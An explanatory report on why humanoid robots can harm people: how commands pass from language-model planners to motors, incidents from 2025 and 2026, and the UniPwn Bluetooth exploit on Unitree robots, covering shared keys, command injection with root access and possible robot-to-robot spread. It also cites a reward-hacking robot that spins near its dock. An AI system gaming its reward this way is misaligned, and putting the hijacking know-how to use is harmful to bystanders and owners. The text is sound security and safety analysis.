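# Why a humanoid robot can suddenly act dangerously towards people when its instructions are false, mixed or badly specified

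## How an instruction becomes movement in a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with a torso, two arms, a head that carries cameras and, in most current models, two legs. Manufacturers intend it for factories, warehouses, hospitals and homes, where it works next to people. It can injure someone even when every part works as designed. It may carry out a command that a stranger sent in the owner's name, a command from someone who had no right to give one, or a genuine command whose author forgot that a person might be in the way.

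All of these look hostile to a bystander, though none requires a motive. An arm coming fast at a face is frightening whether the cause is a forged radio message, a badly chosen goal or a robot throwing out its arms to keep its balance. The motion alone rarely reveals the cause, so an investigator has to trace the instruction back along the path it took.

### From a sentence to a motor

A request such as "bring me the cup" enters the robot through a command channel, which is any path by which an instruction reaches the robot: radio, Bluetooth, a cloud service, speech, or a message between two programs on board. Most humanoids have several. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) lists several for the Unitree G1, a Chinese model, including voice interaction, a cloud connection for remote operation and updates, and ROS 2, an open-source framework that a robot's programs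 use to exchange messages.

This is the natural point to check who is giving the instruction. A phone app can require a login, and ROS 2 has security extensions that make programs prove their identity and reject senders without permission. But Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) found in *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security, that default settings in such message systems often favour ease of use, and that developers only partly deploy the protections, because they reduce performance. Spoken instructions are even less secure, because a speech recogniser turns sound into text that doesn't identify the speaker unless the manufacturer has added a speaker check.

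The text then goes to a task planner, often a large language model, which splits the request into steps: find the cup, walk to it, grasp it, carry it back. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes a planner at Binghamton University that turned a request to cut an apple into six such steps. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, one model plans the task and talks to people, and another handles the movement. The planning model can also call outside tools such as Google Search, so text the owner never wrote can enter the plan.

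Software can at least inspect a written plan. The Binghamton team built a checker, PROTEA, that reviews each step in light of the earlier ones. For example, throwing a cardboard box in the bin is harmless unless the robot put somebody's medicine in it a few steps earlier. One of the researchers told Popular Science that the checker is "reasonably accurate", but that description is too vague to use in designing a kitchen robot. Without a checker of this kind, the rest of the robot carries out the plan without verifying that it matches the request.

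Each step goes next to a learned policy, usually a vision-language-action model (VLA): a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

Here Iₜ stands for the camera images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction, qₜ for the measured state of the robot's own body, and Aₜ for a short run of future actions. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible run of actions, given Iₜ, ℓₜ and qₜ. The formula has no term for the sender, so if no program checked who sent the request before it became ℓₜ, the VLA has no information to check it with.

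The network may also fail to follow the instruction, so a valid request for the cup can end with the robot reaching for something else. Kadam and Parsa review LIBERO-Plus, which tests models by changing a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks in seven ways. Changing the camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the words of the instruction. A network can do well on the unchanged tasks by memorising which movement goes with which scene. Results on a humanoid hint at the same weakness. In its release notes for GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA reports a language-following rate of 93.3%, up from 46.6% for the previous version.

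The VLA usually outputs a target for the body. The whole-body controller, a fast software loop, turns that target into joint commands while keeping the robot balanced. *LeVERB*, a 2025 paper on humanoid control, explains in its review of earlier designs that the two are separate because large models respond too slowly for the constant feedback that balance requires. In one commercial robot, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a slow layer interprets language and the scene, a faster one issues joint targets 200 times a second, and the balance layer runs 1,000 times a second.

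Figure's balance layer receives the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, but no camera images. It therefore cannot distinguish a table from a child, and at best it detects a collision through the joints once the collision has begun. Figure writes that this layer makes every motion smooth, safe and stable, but with those inputs "safe" can hardly mean more than "without falling over". The layers above it must keep the robot clear of people.

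The last step is the motors. In *Humanoid Whole-Body Manipulation via Active Spatial Brain and Generalizable Action Cerebellum* (2026), as in many robots, proportional-derivative controllers convert the target poses into torque. In its simplest form the rule for one joint is

τ = Kₚ(q* − q) − K_d q̇

where q* is the target angle, q the actual angle, q̇ the joint's speed, and Kₚ and K_d are fixed gains. The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor turns. If somebody's arm blocks the way, the gap stays open and the motor keeps pushing, up to whatever torque limit the manufacturer set. A motor drive can check angle, speed, current and temperature. The target q* arrives with no record of the reason for it.

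Some designs remove the intermediate stages. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that maps language and body state directly to low-level actions. This may tie words and movement more closely together, but it leaves no written plan for a checker to read.

This process often fails without an attacker. In Google DeepMind's tests, reported by Innovation Post, the humanoid Apollo running Gemini Robotics 2 picked up objects from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. The company announced a successor in November 2026, claiming gains that included reliability and safety (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Figure says its newer Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its trials in 30 homes that were new to it (Infobae, *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama*, 2026). A failed grasp is usually harmless, but with error rates this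 high, a strange movement is weak evidence of an attack.

### Three conditions for a safe command

A command is safe to carry out if it comes from its stated sender, that sender is authorized to give it, and carrying it out serves the intended purpose without causing harm. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

Suppose a neighbour, as a prank, makes their phone pass for the owner's and tells the robot to fetch the cup. The owner is allowed to give that command but didn't. Nobody gets hurt, but a robot that accepts this forged command would accept a more harmful one sent the same way.

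Suppose a house guest, using her own name, asks the robot to bring a cup. The software identifies her correctly, and the robot delivers the cup safely. But the owner had not given guests permission to direct the robot, so the software should have refused.

The owner might instead ask for the cup when a toddler is standing between it and the robot. The robot has identified the owner correctly, and the owner is allowed to make the request, but if the arm takes the shortest path to the cup, it will hit the child.

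Engineers have good tools for checking commands from the neighbour and the guest. Authentication checks who sent a command and whether anyone altered it, and cryptography does this well when the manufacturer uses it properly. An authorisation list records which person or program may give which commands. Software can finish both checks before the robot moves. Protecting the toddler is harder because whether the movement is safe depends on where people are while it happens, and that can change until the cup is in the owner's hand. Innovation Post reports that Google DeepMind's planning model finds the moment at which an action should stop or finish with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at one metre per second covers nearly a metre in that time.

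Surve and colleagues propose a checkpoint at every interface between two parts of the robot. Each one would verify who may communicate, what they may send and whether it lies within safe bounds, and would keep a record for later audit. This covers the cases of the neighbour and the guest, but it covers the toddler's only if someone has defined "safe bounds" in a form a program can test.

### Why a fence no longer does the job

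An industrial robot arm is bolted to the floor, usually behind a fence. A bad command, whether from a hacker or a typing error, can wreck the product or the arm itself, but the arm cannot hit anyone as long as the fence keeps people out.

Humanoids lack that protection. Surve and colleagues call them "perimeter-less" because they work outside secured facilities, where anyone can walk up to them. They also balance actively, so the controller must constantly coordinate the legs, waist and arms. Even cutting the power can be dangerous because the robot may fall on someone. A factory arm typically repeats a program that an engineer loaded, but a humanoid takes instructions from anyone in the room, a phone, a cloud service and the manufacturer's update server.

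Without the fence, safety and security engineering have to work together. Safety engineering deals with accidents, such as worn parts, faulty sensors and misjudged distances, while security engineering deals with attackers, who choose the fault and when it happens. A safeguard can be much less effective against an attacker than against accidents. If two protections each fail once in a thousand times, independently and by chance, they fail together once in a million, but an attacker who can switch off both can make them fail together at any time.

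Surve and colleagues cite an assessment of Pepper, SoftBank's social robot, that found an attacker could disable safety functions through a programming interface without authentication, so safety engineering alone would not have helped.

Security measures alone may react too late to stop a hacked robot from hitting someone. One intrusion-prevention system in the same survey took roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to react on a mobile service robot. Walking and grasping often run on control loops shorter than 10 milliseconds, so about a hundred cycles can pass before such a system reacts. To soften the blow, a robot also needs a limit on speed or force that acts inside the control loop, applies no matter who sent the command, and that an intruder cannot turn off.

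### The seven-layer model and its scores

Surve and colleagues drew 39 attacks and 35 defences from 89 studies and sorted them into seven layers, from bottom to top: the physical body, sensing and perception, data processing (which includes the real-time control loops), middleware (the message system between programs), decision-making, applications, and the social interface of speech and gesture. The request for the cup enters near the top of this stack and leaves at the bottom as torque. The layers help show how a fault in one can affect another. For example, a false sensor reading can bias the robot's estimate of its own position, causing a sound planner to plan from the wrong place.

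The catalogue is mainly about adversaries, but it also lists reward hacking as an attack. In reward hacking, a learning system collects its reward without doing the job. The survey's example is a household robot that earns reward for staying active near its charging dock and so spins on the spot. Nobody attacked the robot, but its objective was misspecified, meaning that following it exactly produced behaviour its author did not want.

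From this catalogue the survey computes a security score for a robot. Each attack i gets a severity ωᵢ, its estimated likelihood times its impact, and attacks that do not apply to the robot drop out. Each defence j gets a rating γᵢⱼ for how well it counters that attack and a rating μⱼ for how fully the robot implements it. The protection against attack i is then

κᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − γᵢⱼμⱼ)

and the score is the average of κᵢ, weighted by severity. Agility Robotics' Digit came out at 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU at 48.9% and Pepper at 39.9%.

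The researchers estimated Digit's score from public datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario. They attacked none of the three robots to get these numbers, so the score does not mean that Digit repels four attacks in five. The formula also assumes that defences work independently. Two defences that are each 50% effective combine to 75%, but if both depend on the same stolen key, the true figure may be zero. The researchers reran the calculation 1,000 times with inputs varied by up to 25%, which gave margins of three or four points. This tests how much the estimated inputs affect the scores, but not whether the datasheets are right or whether the defences share a weak point.

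The scores also cannot be used to rank the robots because, according to the survey, a simpler machine can score higher merely because it lacks the parts that an attacker would target. The method works better for diagnosing one robot at a time. For the G1 EDU, it points to unauthorised access through programming interfaces, which an engineer can then investigate.

Mayoral-Vilches examined a G1 directly and found fixed cryptographic keys and persistent connections that sent data on the robot's state to outside servers. A datasheet would be unlikely to disclose either. He works for the robot-security firm Alias Robotics, so he has a stake in hands-on testing. He criticises the seven-layer model for organising threats before anyone has much experience of them. He has a point, because Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid when they wrote in 2025. Their likelihood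 estimates therefore rest on vulnerability records, threat reports and expert judgement, and much of the underlying research concerns cars, drones and factory arms.

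## Public incidents from 2025 and 2026 that looked like attacks

Since early 2025, videos of humanoid robots kicking, grabbing or lunging at people have spread widely online, and many viewers have taken the movements for attacks. When reporters could name the manufacturer, it was usually Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the G1 and the taller H1. The explanations range from an admitted operating mistake to a journalist's guess.

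### Two children kicked at shows

The worst injury among these cases happened on 12 November 2025, when a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. Her kindergarten class had come to see the robot perform, and an employee was steering it by remote control. Her mother later watched the surveillance footage and spoke to the business newspaper Yicai (第一财经) for *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026). She said the children were standing around the robot when it took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit her daughter, who had not moved. The girl needed three stitches and eventually lost four teeth, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*.

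The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and misoperated the robot. Local authorities gave reporters much the same account, and added that the robot was in a rehearsal not yet open to the public (羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), from the Yangcheng Evening News). This explanation fits the mother's description of the footage, but it also benefits the museum, because the operator worked for a contractor. The family repeatedly asked for his qualifications and training records, but nobody had produced any by late August 2026, according to the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026)). The parties settled that month, so a court is unlikely to examine the robot's data. Operator error is the best-supported explanation in this group of incidents, but it remains unclear which command the operator sent.

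The second kick became much better known. On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a robot in a blue wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, when it turned and kicked a boy in the stomach. He doubled over in pain, though his parent later said he was all right. The robot was probably a G1, which Futurism says weighs about 70 pounds (32 kg), with joints that can produce over 100 newton metres of torque.

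A claim that the robot was working "as intended" has circulated since this incident. The subtitle of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) attributes it to engineers, but the article names no engineer and gives no source. The Futurism report on which Prada draws does not include the claim. *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), relays Chinese media reports that the park's manager was operating the robot and notes that there was no cordon. The park hung up when the newspaper Dahe Daily phoned to ask what had happened, according to *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), in the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao (星岛头条). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the exact cause as not established.

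"As intended" could still be literally true. TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* points out that robots like this one usually combine remote control with canned action. The operator steers the robot into place and starts a stored routine. The simplest routine is a list of joint positions over time, with no check for people nearby. Sing Tao describes the robot moving steadily forward as it punched and kicked, which would bring each kick closer to the audience. Every motor can follow its target perfectly and the robot can still kick a child in the stomach. If that is what happened in Urumqi, an authorized person gave the command, and the routine had been written without accounting for people nearby.

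A barrier at the right distance would have protected both children whatever the cause. A rough minimum is

d = r + (v_robot + v_child) × t

where r is the reach of the leg, the two speeds are those at which robot and child may approach each other, and t is the time an operator needs to stop the robot. With an assumed reach of 0.7 metres, speeds of 0.5 and 1 metre per second and a one-second reaction, d comes to 2.2 metres. The audience in Urumqi stood well inside that.

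Chinese venues have no common safety rules for robot shows. One amusement-park manager, whom 中国新闻周刊 quotes under the pseudonym Huang Nan, allows only four trained employees to operate his robots. A second person watches for danger at every show, and staff clear the crowd before any large movement. But he says these measures are voluntary and operators don't know what would count as compliance. Anyone who can afford a robot can start a business with it, and a leading manufacturer's humanoid cost 99,000 yuan in 2025. The magazine cites a market estimate that robot rentals in China would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. With that many more shows, there would be more accidents even if each robot were as safe as before.

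### Lunges, an embrace and a fighting stance

In February 2025, an H1 in a bright jacket was greeting spectators at a festival in Tianjin when it moved abruptly towards people behind a barrier. Staff dragged it away, and nobody was injured. OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* dates the incident to 6 February and describes the robot swinging its arms at a spectator. The Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025) dates the footage to 9 February. Asia Business Daily reported that the robot thrust its head forward.

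Oddity Central's *Humanoid Robot Appears to Attack Crowd at Popular Chinese Festival* reports that Unitree called the incident an accident, most likely due to a software setting or a malfunctioning sensor, and said it had taken precautions against a repeat. That explanation covers many possible faults, and Unitree offered no data to narrow them down. Some viewers thought the robot had merely stumbled and was recovering its balance. This is plausible because a two-legged machine that tips forward has to step forward to stay up. If it tips towards a crowd, that step takes it into the crowd, head first and with its arms moving, so a trip over a cable would look much like a lunge.

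On 3 February 2026, a humanoid robot and an elderly spectator collided in a shopping mall in Chengdu, and both fell. The spectator was bruised. Accounts differ on who moved into whom. Witnesses quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator ran into the approaching robot while trying to avoid it. China Newsweek reported that the robot left its preset path and knocked the spectator over.

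During a dance at a sports meet at Xi'an Eurasia University in April 2026, a humanoid turned towards a student, walked up to her and pulled her into an embrace. Staff separated them and she was unhurt. Rediff (2026) reports that a university employee denied the move was part of the routine and blamed a malfunction of the AI program. The company that supplied the robot blamed possible radio interference from drones flying at the venue. This is a separate explanation, because interference can corrupt the signal even when the program works correctly.

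The drone explanation also has a technical weakness. Digital radio links normally attach a checksum to every message, and the receiver discards messages that fail the check. With the 32-bit checksum used in Wi-Fi, random damage goes undetected about once in four billion cases. Interference could therefore plausibly make a robot miss a command to stop or turn, but it could hardly create a valid command to embrace somebody. For interference to explain the video, the embrace must have come from a routine already running, for example a stored arm movement that played in the wrong place because a steering command was lost. The supplier hasn't said whether the routine contained such a movement.

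Gao Huan, a laboratory deputy director at Chongqing Normal University, thought the more likely cause was faults in motion control or execution, together with too few safeguards at the venue. He told reporters that the more important question was why the robot could still touch a person after it began behaving abnormally (Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*). Engineers can work on that question without knowing what caused the abnormal behaviour.

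A September 2026 clip shows a humanoid robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, a customer holds out his hand to the robot, gets no response and gives it a playful shove. The robot then takes up a kung-fu stance and kicks and punches while two employees try to hold it back. Newsbeast mentions no injury and says it is unclear whether the incident was real or staged for publicity.

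A balance controller would respond to a shove with quick steps and perhaps some arm waving, not a fighting stance and a sequence of strikes. Those movements almost certainly came from a stored routine, so someone either started it or had programmed the robot to run it when pushed. An operator out of shot could easily have started it. A spontaneous reaction is therefore unlikely, though this doesn't prove that the shop staged the video.

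### Thrashing on a tether

Two other clips, which are easy to confuse, show robots hanging from a support. In the first, reported in May 2025, an H1 hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory suddenly flails at two engineers. They dodge, and one repositions the support and switches the robot off. Nobody was hurt. heise's *Malfunction* says that the factory is unknown and that a coding error was "probably" responsible. VnExpress' *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* also mentions a coding error, citing only preliminary reports.

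The second clip, which appeared in July 2025, shows an H1 belonging to REK, a robot-fighting company, swinging so violently from a crane that the apparatus crashes down, narrowly missing the technicians. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) quotes the explanation given by Cix Liv of REK: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Nobody has independently verified the clip, so some people wondered whether it was a publicity stunt. When Liv posted it, he asked viewers to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Liv was explaining only his own robot's behaviour. The same explanation might fit the factory robot, but no investigator has confirmed it for either.

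The proposed explanation makes good engineering sense. *A Unified and General Humanoid Whole-Body Controller for Fine-Grained Locomotion* (2025) describes a controller, illustrated on an H1, that takes in measurements of the robot's own body and commands such as walking speed, body height and body pitch. Measurements like these would show the pull of a strap only indirectly, as a movement the controller didn't cause or a correction that didn't work.

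Suppose the torso of a hanging robot leans five degrees forward. On the ground, the controller would press the front of the foot into the floor, and the floor would push the body upright. In the air, the ankle turns but the torso stays where it is, so the controller measures the same error on the next cycle. A controller that responds only to the current error repeats the correction, while one that also takes past errors into account, as many do, corrects harder. Soon it makes bigger movements, such as a recovery step or a swing of the arms. The moving limbs jerk the torso, the strap pulls it back a moment later, and the controller responds as if that pull were a new fall in the opposite direction.

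A very simple model shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Let eₙ be the error on cycle n, k the strength of the correction, and b the amount by which the body responds to it. Then

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − kb) eₙ

On the ground, with kb = 0.5, the error halves every cycle, falling to about 3% after five. In the air, b is close to zero, so the error persists. If the strap swings the body so that each correction pushes with the motion instead of against it, b is effectively negative. With kb = −0.2, the error grows by 20% per cycle and is six times as large after ten cycles, or 0.2 seconds at 50 cycles per second. It stops growing when the motors reach their torque limit, and by then the limbs are swinging at full force.

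The numbers in this example are invented, and a real controller is a neural network with dozens of inputs and outputs. If the developers trained the network only on a robot with its feet on the ground, the same mistake may produce extreme output from the first cycle when the robot is hanging, with no build-up. A record of the joint movements could distinguish this from the gradual failure in the example, because it would show a sudden jump instead of growing swings.

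Either way, the software could prevent it by checking that the feet carry the robot's weight before it starts balancing, and by switching to slow, weak movements when they don't. The same check might help after a fall. Futurism mentions a G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd earlier in 2026, thrashed on the ground and hit a man in the nose hard enough to make it bleed. A controller that is still trying to balance a robot lying on its back has a similar problem, because its corrections no longer have the intended effect. This may be why the G1 thrashed, but that is only a guess.

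### Why a video cannot settle the cause

The table compares the main incidents. The evidence column is the weakest because it contains statements and descriptions of footage but no data from a robot.

| Incident | What the video shows | Explanation and who gave it | Public evidence for it | Injury | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, February 2025 | H1 moves abruptly at people behind a barrier | Unitree: software setting or sensor (Oddity Central) | Company statement only | None | Which of the two, or a stumble |
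| Factory test, reported May 2025 | Hanging H1 flails at two engineers | Press: probably a code error (heise) | None | None | Factory, software in use, whether the feet touched the ground |
| REK test, July 2025 | Hanging H1 thrashes until the crane falls | Liv: balancing with feet off the ground (Ngo) | His own statement | None reported | Whether the clip is genuine |
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | Robot steps forward, spins and kicks a girl, as her mother describes it | Museum: operator misjudged the distance (City News Service) | Mother's description and a statement by local authorities | Four teeth lost, three stitches | Which command the operator sent |
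| Xi'an, April 2026 | Robot turns to a student and embraces her | Supplier: possible drone interference; university: program malfunction (Ticong) | Supplier says drones were flying | None | Whether any signal was lost |
| Urumqi, June 2026 | Probable G1 kicks a boy during a routine | "As intended", from unnamed engineers (Prada) | None; media reports say the manager was operating it | Pain, nothing serious | Whether the kick was a script, a wrong button or a fault |
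| Saratov, September 2026 | Robot strikes out after a shove | None | None | None reported | Whether the shop staged it |

The kick in Urumqi would look the same on camera under at least five explanations. It might have been scripted for that moment, or the operator might have pressed the wrong button. A faulty sensor might have caused the robot to drift from its mark. Interference might have blocked a command to stop, or an intruder might have sent a command to kick.

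Investigators could distinguish most of these possibilities by comparing a log in the remote control of what it sent with a log in the robot of what it received. If the remote control sent a stop command that the robot never received, interference is a good explanation, especially if the robot's radio recorded a weak signal at the time. If the robot received a kick command that the remote control never sent, somebody else probably sent it. If the kick command appears in both logs, the operator gave it, deliberately or by mistake.

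If it appears in neither, the kick came from software already running on the robot. An investigator can then compare the recorded joint angles with the stored routine to check whether the script ran as written. A mismatch points to a fault. To find a sensor fault, the investigator would also need the raw sensor readings. If the robot's estimate of its own position jumps by a metre while the video shows the robot standing still, the estimate was wrong. The video can reveal this error because it is independent of the robot's sensors. It also shows where people stood and how fast the staff reacted, which the robot's logs may not contain.

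Logs can't always reveal an intruder. If someone takes over the operator's own remote control, the remote's log and the robot's log will still match. An intruder with full access to the robot can rewrite its log, unless the robot keeps a tamper-evident provenance log. After the event in Xi'an, the robot went back to its supplier, which was well placed to look for lost signals but has published no records showing whether any were lost.

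The clips are also a poor measure of how often robots malfunction. Malfunctions during development rarely become public, as heise notes, while a robot that seems to attack someone can draw millions of viewers. Some people who post these videos profit from them. After the kick in Urumqi, the park published a video of the robot wearing a note that blamed its master, a legendary martial artist, and advertised non-stop martial arts shows, according to 自由時報. Robots also injure people without looking hostile. Newsbeast mentions a Unitree robot in China that kicked its operator in the groin while he was controlling it.

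No account of these incidents identifies an intruder, so none is a confirmed case of a malicious attack on a humanoid that injured a person. Such an attack is possible, since researchers have hijacked a humanoid in a staged demonstration, and nobody can rule one out for the incidents in the table without logs. But the cases of the two kicked children have a simpler explanation. According to the published accounts, someone was already steering the robot by remote control, and the children stood within reach of its leg with no barrier to keep them back.

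## Unitree's Bluetooth setup flaw and commands from unverified senders

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw that gave anyone within Bluetooth range full control of the computer inside a Unitree robot without the owner's password. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, to the magazine's knowledge. By late 2025, a stranger could have used the flaw to take over the models that appear in many of the videos of robots kicking and lunging, although no investigator has found an intruder behind those incidents of 2025 and 2026.

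### How the setup service let strangers in

A new robot has no Wi-Fi connection, so its owner must send it the network's name and password another way. Unitree, like many manufacturers, uses Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. The owner's phone sends the details, and a small program on the robot passes them to the operating system.

Unitree built the same encryption key into every robot, so anyone who extracted it from one had it for all of them. The identity check only tested whether the sender could encrypt a fixed value, which was also the same on every robot. The setup program also didn't check that the network details were only a name and a password, so a sender could enter commands instead. The robot would run them with root privileges, which give unrestricted control of its computer.

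The last mistake matters even if Unitree repairs the identity check. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous, notes that a proper check would keep strangers out, but any user who passed it could still gain root privileges. A guest allowed to set up the robot's Wi-Fi shouldn't also be able to control its legs.

The affected models are the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1 and H1. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds the R1, another humanoid. AHA! says the flaw exists on every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with current firmware (the robot's built-in software), but it lists tested versions only for the Go2 and G1. The reason for including the H1 and B2 is in the US National Vulnerability Database, where *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) describes all four models as sharing common firmware. Robots with the same firmware probably have the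 same flaw, though a test on an H1 would be better evidence.

AHA! estimated the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for security vulnerabilities. This estimate treats the attacker as already having a basic user account, an assumption AHA! calls somewhat misleading. It also treats the attack as having no effect on the robot's availability, although the published demonstration restarts the robot. Changing both assumptions raises the score to 8.8. Neither score accounts for injuries, because CVSS only measures lost secrecy, altered data and interrupted service.

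### Disclosure and Unitree's response

According to AHA!'s timeline, the researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, and on 20 July the company indicated a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped replying that month. Makris already had a bad history with the company because he had found a backdoor in its Go1 robot dog. He posted the shared keys publicly in July, and the full method followed in September.

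Publishing a working attack before a fix exists helps attackers too. The argument for doing so is that owners can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. But he added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which is beyond most owners. Private warnings don't always work either. Makris says he and his colleagues tried to alert Nottinghamshire Police in England, which was testing a Go2, and that the force ignored them.

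On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon release updates. PC Gamer's *Horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots* quotes the company thanking users for helping it find vulnerabilities. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw. The security firm Positive Technologies' database entry, *PT-2025-39519 · Unitree · Unitree B2+3* (2025), still listed no fixed version when it was last updated in February 2026. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, written after August 2026, cites a Tech Times report that independent researchers had documented no public patch.

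The later reports are weak evidence that the flaw remains, since Unitree may have fixed it without announcing which version has the fix. But owners who want to know whether their G1 is safe have no version number to compare it with.

### What the researchers showed and what they inferred

The code that Makris and Finisterre published restarts the robot, which proves that a stranger can run a command with root privileges. The restart alone could hurt someone if it makes a humanoid fall in mid-stride.

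Makris said an attacker could also hide a program in the robot's startup routine that copies data off the robot and blocks new firmware. This is credible, since root privileges allow it on almost any computer. It is also plausible that an attacker could steer the robot into a person. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's programs exchange unencrypted messages, and an intruder with root privileges could probably insert movement commands. But none of these accounts describes anyone using UniPwn to make a humanoid walk or strike a person.

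Most alarmingly, the researchers claim that an infected robot could scan for nearby Unitree robots and take them over automatically. AHA! describes a hypothetical attacker who seizes a police robot during a hostage situation and walks it towards others to infect them. The reasoning is sound, because every robot has the necessary radio and they all share the same key. However, the published demonstration did not include one robot infecting another.

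How far an infection would spread also depends on where the robots are. Let n be the number of vulnerable robots that come within range of an infected one before somebody cleans it, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each infected robot then infects on average

R = n × p

others, and an outbreak dies out if R stays below 1. A robot alone in a home has n = 0. If a rental company keeps ten in one storeroom, n is 9 for the first infected robot, and even a 20% success rate gives R = 1.8. The company then sends those robots out to shows where they may meet others. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* makes a similar point without the arithmetic, noting that real spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots.

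Alias Robotics' assessment of the G1 also mixes firm findings with doubtful ones. Mayoral-Vilches gives the robot's security a B+ and credits it with having no hardcoded secrets. Yet the same report describes a fixed key, shared by all G1s, that his team recovered in under 0.02 seconds. The key protects the outer of two encryption layers around the robot's configuration files. The inner layer, which depends on each robot's hardware, withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. The B+ may be fair for the protection of those files, but it is a poor measure of whether a stranger can command the robot.

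The team also alleges in its assessment that the G1 transmits audio and video to servers in China. The messages it captured contained battery levels, joint positions and program status. In the shorter paper with Makris and Finisterre, the team concedes that its limited inspection could not confirm the surveillance. Live video was unlikely during the test, because the robot sent only 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second. At the 1.03 megabits per second given in the assessment, it would have sent about 77 megabytes. Unitree denies collecting private data without the user's authorization. Alias also develops the security software that the assessment recommends, which gives it an interest in alarming results. The evidence is much stronger for the finding that the robot regularly sends data about its state to outside servers without notifying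 the user.

### Why encryption doesn't identify the sender

Unitree encrypted its Bluetooth messages, but strangers could still send commands because anyone could look up the key. Encryption hides a message from people who lack the key. It provides evidence about who sent the message only if very few people have the key.

A secret key isn't always enough either, because with some forms of encryption an attacker can alter a message without being able to read it. In a stream cipher, for example, the sender combines the message m with a secret string of bits s, using an operation ⊕ that flips a bit of m wherever s has a 1. The receiver reverses this by applying s again. If someone flips a few bits d along the way, the receiver gets

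(m ⊕ s ⊕ d) ⊕ s = m ⊕ d

so the same bits flip in the decrypted command. If the number 1 in a speed field is 0001 in binary, flipping the first bit makes it 1001, or 9. The attacker needs to know roughly where the speed is in the message, but not the key.

The robot can also open an encrypted connection without confirming who is at the other end. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's chat program connects to an outside server with certificate checks switched off. A certificate is a signed statement of who owns a server's key. Without checking it, the program may set up a properly encrypted connection with an impostor.

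Robot makers had had years of warning about these weaknesses by the time Unitree designed its setup service. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci and colleagues showed that they could override a surgeon's commands to the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery, and could misuse its emergency stop to halt it with a single message. Mayoral-Vilches credits *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), by Quarta and colleagues, with finding firmware backdoors and ways around authentication that nobody would have predicted from an abstract model.

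### How a robot can check a command

The standard remedy starts with a different secret key for each robot, shared only with its owner's phone. For every command the phone calculates a tag, a short string of bits that depends on the key, the command and a counter:

t = MAC(K, n ‖ m)

K is the key, n is the counter, m is the command, and ‖ means that the phone joins n and m before calculating the tag, t. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without K. The phone sends n, m and t. The robot calculates the tag itself and accepts the command only if the two tags match and n is higher than the last counter it accepted.

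Suppose the robot has accepted command 40, and the owner sends command 41, "walk forward one metre". The tag is correct and 41 is higher than 40, so the robot walks and stores the number 41. A stranger who recorded the message then plays it back. The tag is still correct, because the owner's phone made it, but the robot rejects the message because 41 is not higher than the stored number. If the stranger changes the counter to 42, the tag no longer matches and the robot rejects that message too. The owner then sends the real command 42, "stop", and the robot accepts it.

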